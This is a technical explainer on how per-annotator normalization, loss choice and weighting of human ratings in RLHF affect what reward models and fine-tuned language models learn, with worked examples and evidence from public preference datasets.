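# How per-annotator normalization of ratings and rewards changes what fine-tuned models learn

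## How annotators' judgments train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgments of its responses. Annotators rate or compare the responses, and developers fit a separate reward model to their judgments. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators differ in how generously they score, how much of a five-point scale they use, and how consistent their answers are over time. Per-annotator normalization is any step that makes their judgments more comparable before or during training, for instance by subtracting each person's average rating. It affects how much each annotator influences the reward model, and through it the fine-tuned model.

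Before RLHF was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it to train agents on simulated robot tasks and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they had contractors compare clips one to two seconds long, then trained the agents on a reward fitted to those choices. In current language models, RLHF is one of several training stages. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside training on answers that a program can check, and says RLHF is used for qualities that are hard to quantify, such as style.

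### One prompt from start to finish

In a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, the model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting training record consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one.

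The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model until the number for the Ramaphosa answer tends to exceed the number for the Zuma answer, and likewise for the other pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a team of about 40 contractors and 33,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method became standard. The contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs. They were supposed to work out what the prompt's writer wanted and judge the responses by that.

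Then the annotators drop out of the process. The policy, which is the language model in training, writes new responses to new prompts; the reward model scores them; and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

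maximise: average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is a measure of how far their response probabilities have come apart. The number λ sets the price of drifting. (Most papers write it as β, but that letter has another job below.)

Some developers skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that the same comparisons can train the policy directly. The reward is implied by how much more likely a response has become since this training began. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, so the same questions arise about how much weight each annotator's comparisons get.

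### Ratings, comparisons and stated strengths

Annotators can give three kinds of judgment. In an absolute rating, they score one response, say from 1 to 5. In a binary comparison, they choose the better of two responses. In a comparison with a stated strength, they also mark whether it is slightly better, better or much better. Comparisons are the usual training data, according to Lambert, and even when annotators mark a strength on a five-point or eight-point scale, most developers keep only the choice of response for training. Meta used the strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns.

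In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected all three kinds on the same prompts and responses. Ratings and preferences mostly agreed: the difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, because a five-point scale is too coarse to capture such differences. Comparisons have a different limitation, which is that they don't show whether both responses were good or both were bad.

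### The two standard losses

For comparisons, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first devised for paired contests:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo points predicts how often one beats the other. The reward model's parameters are those that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising, over all records, the average of

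loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss on this record is 0.13 if the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer, and 2.13 if it scores the Zuma answer 2 points higher.

For ratings, the usual loss is the squared error (r(x, y) − s)², where s is the annotator's score. When several people rate one response, the mean of their scores minimizes the total squared error, so scores of 5, 3 and 3 pull the reward towards 3.67. A regression reward model therefore estimates the average rating the pool of annotators would give.

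Wang and colleagues compared regression and Bradley-Terry reward models on matched data. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses first, regression on helpfulness scored 93.0. The best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch, which gave more weight to strong preferences, scored 92.7, and the plain version scored 91.5. So the choice of loss made little difference to accuracy. This is weak evidence about annotators, because the team merged each item's labels into one before training, and RewardBench allows only one right answer per pair.

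### Why a reward has no natural unit or zero

Adding 10 to the reward of every response changes no predicted choice, since the formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B). *Direct Preference Optimization* states the stronger result that two reward functions predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer about South Africa 50 points above every poem without affecting the predicted choices or the optimal policy.

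The unit is arbitrary too, for a less obvious reason. Suppose annotators vary in sharpness, β, which is how consistently they pick the response with the higher reward:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β it is nearly certain. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves their product unchanged, so no set of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. The standard loss fixes β at 1, which makes the unit of reward depend on how noisy the annotators are. If 88% of them choose A over B, the fitted reward gap is 2. If the same people work in a hurry and only 73% choose A, the fitted gap is 1, even though the responses are the same. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write the noise as a scale that divides the gap between two options, and note that this scale can be absorbed into the utilities.

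A shift disappears in policy training but a change of scale does not. The best policy under the penalised objective has the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. A constant added to all the rewards for a prompt cancels against Z(x). Doubling the rewards, by contrast, has the same effect as halving λ, and the policy moves further from where it began.

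Developers therefore have to pick a zero and a scale themselves. Christiano and colleagues set the rewards to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) used a standard deviation of 0.05, which the researchers found by experiment because training was very sensitive to it. The InstructGPT team shifted the rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero. These adjustments apply to the whole reward model, and if the scale is wrong, changing λ will fix it. But changing λ can't fix a scale that differs from one part of the data to another. If careful annotators judged the medical prompts and hurried ones judged the poems, the reward gaps will be wide for medicine and narrow for poetry, and no single λ will suit both.

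Ratings have the same problem, even though the form supplies a unit and a zero. Each annotator decides what a point on the form means, so one annotator's 4 may be another's 3.

### Training without normalization is also a choice

Neither of the standard losses has a term for who made the judgment. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the usual practice as pooling all the comparisons and fitting one reward model to them. Although pooling leaves the judgments unadjusted, it rests on a strong assumption. In one version, given by Sun and colleagues, every response has a true utility, each annotator perceives it with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution every time. An annotator who always likes the shorter answer violates this assumption because the draws are no longer independent. A careless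 annotator also violates it, because their draws vary more widely than other people's. Liu and colleagues describe the assumption as all annotators sharing one preference mechanism, and warn that ignoring the differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward.

Developers often make further choices before computing the loss. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments on each pair and rounded their mean to a whole number. They discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three lay more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples whose mean came out at zero. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. The procedure is sensible if an outlying judgment is a mistake, but it also excludes an annotator's judgment on any pair where they stood apart from the others.

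Outsiders can rarely redo such decisions. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that HelpSteer2, the parent dataset, contains merged scores and no annotator identities, and that few preference datasets keep each person's labels. The companies behind the major models almost stopped reporting on their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022, according to an analysis cited in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

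A developer who does know who judged what can choose among several treatments, each of which changes annotators' weight, meaning how much their judgments move the learned reward:

- Centring subtracts each annotator's mean rating, which removes the offset (how high or low that person scores on average, for the same responses).
- Z-scoring goes on to divide by the annotator's standard deviation, so that everyone's ratings have the same spread.
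- Rank-only treatment keeps which response an annotator preferred and discards by how much.
- Annotator-specific sharpness replaces the common β of 1 with a value fitted to each person.
- Eliciting intensity means asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response, and training on the answer.
- Normalization during policy training rescales the rewards after the reward model has produced them.

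### Two purposes

Whether one of these steps corrects or distorts the data depends on what the judgments are for. One use is *estimating a shared quality*, as when four thermometers measure the temperature of a living room. The room has one true temperature, and each thermometer has its own error. If one always reads two degrees high, it is right to subtract two degrees from its readings.

The same household then has to decide where to set the thermostat. One person always asks for two degrees more than the rest. The difference is her preference, not a misreading, so subtracting it would discard what the others wanted to learn from her. This is a problem of *aggregating preferences*. People want different things, no setting is the correct one, and the household has to decide how to combine their wishes.

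A single prompt can raise both problems. Ramaphosa succeeded Zuma, so an annotator who chose the Zuma answer made an error. But if both answers had named Ramaphosa and only one had advised checking a recent source, some people would find the advice useful and others would call it padding, and nobody would be mistaken.

Researchers in several fields also distinguish errors about a true answer from legitimate disagreement. In social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions, epistemic voting deals with cases where there is a truth to recover. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) explains that the best voting rule in those cases depends on how the voters err, while other rules suit cases where disagreement is legitimate. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it hides a true label and signal when it comes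 from people's own beliefs and experience, and places labeling tasks on a spectrum between the two. The instructions can also show which kind of judgment a task is meant to collect. InstructGPT's contractors had to work out someone else's intention, which is closer to estimation. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the 3,603 people in five countries who contributed to the Community Alignment dataset were instructed to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric.

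Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, draws a finer distinction, between three models of what annotators do. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the population, to decide how the system should behave. Extension and evidence about plain facts are both forms of estimation, and a majority label is often good enough for them. Authority belongs with aggregation, where the choice of how to combine votes needs a moral argument. Evidence about what a community believes falls in between, because the fact to be estimated is a spread of opinion, which a single majority label would lose. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing one of these models for each, which seems right for prompts like the one about the president.

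Both purposes assume that the annotator had an opinion to report, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt is always true in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that disagreement is mainly random error when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable opinions and can express those opinions on the form. Many clear-cut quality judgments plausibly meet those conditions, but judgments about values often do not. When the researchers filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

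## What gives one annotator more weight than another

There are three ways to measure an annotator's weight:

- *Label share* is the fraction of all training labels that one annotator supplied.
- *Gradient share* is the fraction of the total push on the reward that comes from that annotator's labels. The gradient is the slope of the loss, and each training step moves the reward model downhill along it.
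- *Power* is the ability to change which response ends up with the highest reward.

Even in a simple vote, a person's share of the votes can differ from their influence on the result. If three people hold 45%, 45% and 10% of the votes and a majority wins, any two can outvote the third, so the person with 10% can swing the result as often as either of the others.

Now take three invented annotators who each score the same three responses to one prompt out of 100:

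| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95 | 5 | 50 |
| Ben | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| Chi | 55 | 65 | 63 |

Each annotator gave a third of the labels. The numbers were made up so that three common ways of combining scores produce three different winners. They don't show how often that happens with real annotators.

### Averaged ratings

Under squared-error loss, a score s pushes the reward r(y) towards itself with a force proportional to s − r(y). The pushes balance when r(y) equals the mean score. If the same k annotators rate responses A and B, and the model can fit each response exactly, then

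r(A) − r(B) = (1/k) · Σᵢ [sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B)]

where sᵢ(A) is annotator i's score for A. Each annotator moves the reward gap by their own gap divided by k.

For P and Q, Ana's gap is +90, so she adds 30 points to the reward gap. Ben and Chi each have a gap of −10 and each subtract 3.3. P finishes 23.3 points ahead, although two of the three annotators prefer Q. Ana supplied a third of the labels, but her gap accounts for 82% of the combined size of the three gaps (90 points out of 110). It would take nine annotators with Ben's scores to cancel out hers. Only the range of the scale limits this effect. On a five-point form, an annotator who uses the full range can create a gap of 4, while one who gives only 3s and 4s can create a gap of 1.

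An annotator's offset works differently, because its effect depends on who rated what. If Ben rates both responses and adds the same amount to every score, that amount cancels in sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B). In HelpSteer2, each annotator rates both responses, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) derives each person's preference from the difference between their two overall scores, counting a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one. A wide spread does not cancel, so an annotator with one reaches the 2-point threshold more often.

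Offsets stop cancelling when different people rate the two responses. Chi's scores are exactly 5 points below Ben's throughout, and both of them prefer Q to R by 2 points. But if only Ben rates R and only Chi rates Q, R gets 68 and Q gets 65, so R wins by 3 against the wishes of both. In general the fitted gap becomes

r(A) − r(B) = (gap in opinion) + (mean offset of A's annotators − mean offset of B's annotators)

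If developers assign annotators at random, the offset term averages out over many pairs, though it adds noise to each one. If generous annotators mostly rate one model's responses, or responses in one language, the reward model learns to favour that model or language.

### Binary labels

Let Δ be the reward gap r(A) − r(B), and let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. In this notation, the Bradley-Terry loss is

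loss = −y · log σ(Δ) − (1 − y) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

Its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − y. Training moves against the slope, so the label pushes Δ by

y − σ(Δ)

This number lies between −1 and 1. Ana's 90-point preference for P over Q and Ben's 10-point preference for Q over P each become one label. When Δ is zero, each label pushes by 0.5, so Ben's and Chi's labels together outweigh Ana's.

A label pushes the model less as the model's prediction gets closer to it. Suppose 88 of 100 labels choose A. The pushes balance when the gap Δ is 2, where σ(Δ) is 0.88. Each of the 88 labels then pushes the gap up by 0.12, and each of the other 12 pushes it down by 0.88, for a total of about 10.6 in each direction. Those 12 labels supply half of the gradient by size, yet the model still favors A, so a label's share of the gradient at one moment in training is a poor measure of its influence on the result.

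Annotators' pushes can also cancel out, leaving no response ranked first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two-thirds of the pooled preferences favor the first response over the second, two-thirds favor the second over the third, and two-thirds favor the third over the first. No reward can reproduce all three majorities, and the reward with the lowest loss gives every response the same score.

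### Counting people instead of labels

Since no binary label can push harder than 1, annotators gain weight mainly by labelling more. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) defines the total loss as a sum over each voter's comparisons, so a voter with more comparisons contributes more terms. The paper's voters are principles such as helpfulness, but the formula is the same for people.

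Some annotators can label far more than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's data. The counts in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* are more even, but the most active annotator still completed 249 conversations, while the median annotator completed 26, which gave 67 comparisons.

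Developers can instead give each person the same total. With N labels in all, k annotators, nᵢ labels from annotator i, and ℓᵢⱼ the loss on that annotator's label j, the two versions are

each label equal: (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

each annotator equal: (1/k) · Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) · Σⱼ ℓᵢⱼ

Under the second formula, the annotator with 249 conversations has the same total weight as the median annotator, so each of their conversations counts about a tenth as much.

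The InstructGPT team made this kind of correction for prompts. Longer rankings yield more pairs, so without it the prompts with the longest rankings would have dominated the reward model's training. As Lambert explains, the team averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt, which also reduced overfitting.

Theoretical papers often assume that all annotators have equal weight. Dong and colleagues define the pooled preference as the unweighted average of every annotator's choice probability. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) draws an annotator uniformly at random for each query, which makes label shares equal on average. Results proved under this assumption need not hold for a dataset in which 20 people gave most of the labels.

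Weighting annotators equally makes the average less precise when some give many more labels than others. Suppose one annotator gives 180 labels and another gives 20, all equally noisy. The average of their two averages is only as precise as a plain average of 72 labels, because half of it depends on the 20. This wastes information if the goal is to estimate a shared quality and both annotators are equally accurate. But if the goal is to aggregate preferences, the loss of precision may be worth accepting, because having worked more hours is a weak reason for having more say.

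Annotators with equal total weight can still have unequal influence on a given prompt. An annotator who judged only poems puts all of their weight on poems, and if only one person judged a prompt, there are no other labels on it to correct theirs.

### Stated margins

When annotators say how strongly they prefer a response, developers can add that strength to the loss in two ways. Write Δ for the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and m for the stated margin. In Lambert's example, scores of 5 and 2 give a margin of 3. Llama 2's loss subtracts the margin inside the logistic function:

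loss = −log σ(Δ − m), with push 1 − σ(Δ − m)

The alternative multiplies the whole loss by the margin:

loss = −m · log σ(Δ), with push m · (1 − σ(Δ))

A larger margin pushes harder in both cases, but not in the same pattern:

| | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Margin of 3, subtracted | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Margin of 3, multiplied | 1.50 | 0.36 |

Subtracting the margin from the reward gap keeps the label's gradient below 1 but makes it last longer, until the gap has passed the margin. Multiplying the loss by three has the same effect as entering the label three times.

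Whether the margin is subtracted or multiplied can decide which response gets the higher reward. Suppose one annotator prefers A with a margin of 3 and two prefer B with a margin of 1. Training on plain binary labels puts B ahead by 0.69. Subtracting the margins increases B's lead to 1.03, because the majority's margins count too and the gradient from the lone annotator's label can't exceed 1 in size. Only multiplying lets the strong minority outweigh the mild majority here, putting A ahead by 0.41, because A's label has a weight of 3 and B's two labels have a combined weight of 2. If developers compute the margins from annotators' own ratings, annotators whose ratings are widely spread regain some of the extra weight that binary labels had taken away.

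### From the reward gap to the model

So far Δ has moved freely, as if each pair had its own reward gap. A real reward model has one set of parameters for every pair, and a label changes the gap by changing those parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, split the gradient of one comparison into two factors:

(σ(Δ) − 1) · ∇(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The first factor is the bounded push described earlier. The second is the reward gap's sensitivity to the parameters, which tends to grow with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. The researchers found that gradients rose with this distance among pairs on which the model was equally wrong.

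On RewardBench, the two responses in a reasoning pair were closest together, and these pairs had the smallest average gradients. A typical pair contains correct code and a nearly identical version with one bug. Responses in safety pairs, where one may refuse and the other comply, were further apart. An annotator who checks code can therefore contribute a smaller share of the gradient than one who judges refusals, even with the same number of labels. Xie and colleagues propose dividing each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning category. The method does not use annotator identity, but it would shift weight between annotators who work on different kinds of prompt.

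Even when one annotator supplies every label, the learned reward can contradict one of that annotator's comparisons. In an example from Hollender and Kraiczy, a single annotator ranks response a above c and c above b. Responses b and c have almost the same features, and a is far from both. With a limit on the size of the parameters, the best linear reward correctly ranks a above both b and c but puts b above c, contradicting the annotator.

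A better measure than the gradient is how far the finished model would move if a label counted slightly more. Statisticians call this the influence function:

influence of a label = −H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ is the label's gradient and H is the curvature of the total loss. Curvature is high where many other labels already constrain the reward, so the same gradient has less effect there than on a topic few people judged. Summing the influence of one annotator's labels estimates the effect of a small change in that person's weight.

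Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made influence functions practical for language models, partly by compressing each label's gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB. They measured influence on a small validation set, and the choice of set affects which labels the method flags. For example, a set of short, helpful answers exposes labels that reward length. Human reviewers checked 100 labels that the method had flagged in Anthropic's helpfulness data and judged 47 of them wrong. But the method estimates the effects of small changes, so it can't by itself show whether removing an annotator would change the winner.

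### Three rules and three winners

Raw means give Ana, Ben and Chi's responses these rewards:

- P: (95 + 60 + 55) / 3 = 70.0
- Q: (5 + 70 + 65) / 3 = 46.7
- R: (50 + 68 + 63) / 3 = 60.3

P wins. Subtracting each annotator's mean would lower all three rewards by 59 and change nothing else, because everyone rated everything. Z-scoring also divides by each annotator's standard deviation:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | P | Q | R |
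|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 36.7 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 66 | 4.3 | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Chi | 61 | 4.3 | −1.39 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Average z-score | | | −0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

R now wins, although it was nobody's first choice. All three annotators have the same overall spread, but they don't have the same weight on every pair. Most of Ben's and Chi's spread comes from their low ratings of P, so each prefers Q to R by only 0.46. Ana prefers R to Q by 1.22, which is more than their two margins combined.

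A Borda count uses only the rankings and gives a response one point for each response it beats. Ana ranks them P, R, Q, which gives 2 points to P and 1 to R. Ben and Chi both rank them Q, R, P, so each gives 2 points to Q and 1 to R. The totals are 2 for P, 4 for Q and 3 for R, so Q wins. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the nine underlying comparisons produces the same order, with rewards of about 0.47 for Q, 0 for R and −0.47 for P.

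The right winner depends on what Ana's scores mean. The raw mean gives a bad result if P contains a dangerous error that only Ben and Chi noticed, but it may give a good one if the answer affects only Ana. The example also depends on having three responses, because z-scoring within a single pair would turn every annotator's two scores into +1 and −1, which keeps only the ranking. Developers who z-score pairs therefore need each annotator's ratings from many prompts.

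### Who can change the winner

Removing one annotator at a time shows who has power under each rule:

| Rule | Winner | Without Ana | Without Ben or Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | P | Q | P |
| Mean z-score | R | Q | R |
| Borda count | Q | Q | Three-way tie |

Under both raw means and z-scoring, Ana is the only annotator whose removal changes the result, even though z-scoring equalizes the spreads. Under the Borda count, removing Ana changes nothing, but removing either Ben or Chi produces a tie. Each annotator's label share is one-third in all three rows.

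Removing annotators can also skew real data in one direction. In the harmfulness ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed, the more consistent half of the annotators rated content 13.2 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half did. Filtering out inconsistent annotators therefore reduces the influence of the more permissive ones. The researchers leave open whether this filtering produces a better reward model.

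Annotators can also gain influence by exaggerating. Under raw means, Ben can make Q win by scoring it 100 and the others 0, which gives averages of 50.0, 56.7 and 37.7. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study an existing method that learns from diverse preferences. They prove that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the final policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

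Their remedy is to fit a separate reward to each annotator and take the median of the fitted parameters. Applying a median directly to the scores here gives 60 for P, 65 for Q and 63 for R. Q wins, and no score from Ana could raise P above 60 or lower Q below 65. But a median also ignores how much Ana cares when she reports honestly. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k annotators, any method that fully removes the incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare. Their own method removes the incentive only approximately, and it needs extra assumptions to do better than 1/k.

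Checking only whether an annotator changes the winner misses some of their influence, because the policy also responds to the size of the reward gap. Under the penalized objective, raising the gap between A and B by g multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by exp(g/λ), so an annotator who never changes a winner can still make the policy write one response much more often.

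## Why annotators rate differently

An annotator whose scores lie far apart pulls harder on the reward model than one whose scores sit close together. Whether that is a fault depends on the reason for the gaps. The annotator may care more than other people do, or may just like the ends of the scale. Four kinds of difference can look alike in the data:

| Difference | Example | Data that would reveal it | Still easy to confuse with |
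|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Ben scores everything 5 points above Chi | Both rate the same responses | Ben really liking the responses more |
| Spread | Ana uses 5 to 95, Ben uses 60 to 70 | Both rate the same responses, good and bad | Ana having stronger opinions |
| Inconsistency | Ana gives one response 40, and later 70 | The same person rates it again | A real change of mind |
| Values or stakes | Ana always wants the shorter answer | Repeated ratings, plus her reasons | Ana reading the question differently |

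A simple model shows how far ratings alone can separate them:

sᵢ(y) = aᵢ + bᵢ · uᵢ(y) + eᵢ

Here uᵢ(y) is how good annotator i thinks response y is, and sᵢ(y) is the score they give it. The number aᵢ moves all their scores up or down, bᵢ sets how much of the scale they use to express a given difference in opinion, and eᵢ is an error that changes each time. If the errors are unrelated to the opinions, then

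spread² = bᵢ² · Var(uᵢ) + Var(eᵢ)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. So the standard deviation that z-scoring divides by mixes a person's use of the scale, the strength of their opinions and their error.

Having annotators rate the same responses twice can isolate the error. If an annotator has forgotten the first scores, the two scores for each response differ only by error, and the variance of the difference is twice Var(eᵢ). Suppose an annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the differences between repeats have a standard deviation of 17. The error then has a standard deviation of about 12, which leaves 16 for opinion and use of the scale together (16² + 12² = 20²).

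Ratings alone don't show how much of that 16 comes from the strength of an annotator's opinions and how much comes from bᵢ, because doubling the first and halving the second gives the same scores. The offset is ambiguous too, since a strict scorer and a person who dislikes the responses both produce low averages. Telling these explanations apart takes evidence from outside the scale, such as the annotator's reasons or a choice that requires them to give something up.

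### What the public datasets recorded

Four datasets supply most of the evidence on disagreement, and each has only some of the data needed:

| Dataset | Judgments | Same item, several people | Same item, same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PluriHarms | 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100 | All 150 prompts | Similar prompts only |
| PRISM | 1,500 people rated replies to their own prompts on a slider | 40 replies, by chance | 44 replies, mostly side by side |
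| MultiPref | Annotators chose between two responses and marked the strength | 10,000 pairs, four people each | None reported |
| HelpSteer2 | Annotators rated two responses from 1 to 5 | 12,000 pairs, three to five people each | None reported |

The Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries, consists of comparisons between responses. An annotator's tendency to rate everything high or low doesn't affect which of two responses they choose, so the dataset can provide evidence about annotators' values and inconsistency but not about how people in those countries use a rating scale.

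### Offset and use of the scale

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the best placed of the four to measure offset, since everyone rated every prompt. It also gave participants an example for each end of the scale: a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and a request for help trafficking children for 100. These examples fixed the ends, but participants placed everything else by their own judgment, and they disagreed most in the middle of the scale.

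People who had experienced more online toxicity, or who used social media more, tended to give higher harm ratings, while participants who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones. These and other personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Differences between annotators could account for more of the variance, since the researchers measured only some traits. The cause of these differences is also unclear. Someone who has seen a lot of online abuse may recognize harm that others miss, or may just give high ratings more readily.

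Li and colleagues also found that personalization helped models predict the ratings. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of one person's ratings as examples, its predictions of that person's other ratings were off by about 20 points on average, compared with 25 when the examples were group averages. Although the researchers connect this gain to people's differing values, it would appear even if people differed only in offset, because the model can also learn from 100 ratings how high someone tends to score.

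Offsets are much harder to measure in PRISM. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants born in 75 countries, who wrote their own prompts and rated replies from up to four randomly chosen models. They rated on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and hid the number. Scores bunched at 1 and 100, the ends of the slider, and at 50, where it started. The researchers plotted scores by age, region and other traits, but a group with high scores may just have asked easier questions.

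In 40 cases, different people happened to receive the same reply to the same prompt. The highest and lowest scores in each case differed by 35 points on average. Eight people rated the reply "Hello! How can I assist you today?", with scores ranging from 21 to 100. Values seem unlikely to divide people over a greeting, so much of that range probably comes from how people used the slider, or from having no opinion to report. However, 40 cases are too few to estimate any rater's offset, and 26 of them had only two raters.

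Some people habitually choose the ends of a rating scale, which survey researchers call *extreme response style*. If this habit is more common in one country than another, equal scores from the two countries won't mean equal opinions. Ghafouri and colleagues cite psychometric research that has repeatedly found survey questions working differently across demographic and cultural groups. PluriHarms has only US annotators, and PRISM has annotators from many countries but almost no shared items, so neither dataset can be used to test this properly for language models.

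An annotator's offset may change from one task to the next. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new annotators re-rated PRISM responses. The average from those who read the text differed from the original participants' by only 0.4 points, but those who heard the responses as audio scored them 7 points higher. An annotator's average on one kind of task may therefore be the wrong one to subtract on another.

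### Inconsistency

Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person rated identical replies to the same prompt. The scores differed by 5.8 points on average, though the median difference was 1. Nearly all of these replies appeared together, because two related models had produced the same words. The result therefore shows how precisely people can place a slider, but it is weak evidence of whether they would give the same score next week.

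Ghafouri and colleagues looked for instability more broadly by comparing the scores that the same person gave to similar items. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. Some of these differences may be justified, since similar prompts can deserve different scores, and the researchers had to accept looser matches in PluriHarms.

They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. In one of those 14, a person gave both 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. The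 gap averaged 35 points across the 44 cases, but typical inconsistency is lower because the researchers selected these cases for their large gaps.

Ratings also varied with a prompt's wording. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave two requests for help bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems scores of 100 and 0.

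Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so developers can't use them to find inconsistent annotators. Annotators with a higher offset, meaning a higher average harm rating, also tended to be less inconsistent, with a correlation of −0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the scale, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

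Ghafouri and colleagues argue that measuring preferences is a social-science problem that developers should address before deciding how to combine the measurements. Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no stable opinion and answered anyway. If annotators do the same, fitting a scale to each one rescales the noise without removing it. The social sciences don't have a ready-made solution, though. Lambert notes that different fields have settled on their own methods without resolving the theory, and that some economists doubt preferences can be measured at all.

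Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different causes of variation in ratings need different remedies. Developers should discount an answer from someone with no opinion, but if an annotator misunderstood the form, they should fix the form. This is a reply to the objection that a better statistical model could handle the problem, for example by giving each annotator their own noise level. They seem right, because a noise parameter can't distinguish an annotator with no opinion from one who misunderstood the form.

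### Different values and different readings

To find out why people disagree, the *Diverging Preferences* team read contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes on 100 pairs from each dataset, then three of them labeled 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
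| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
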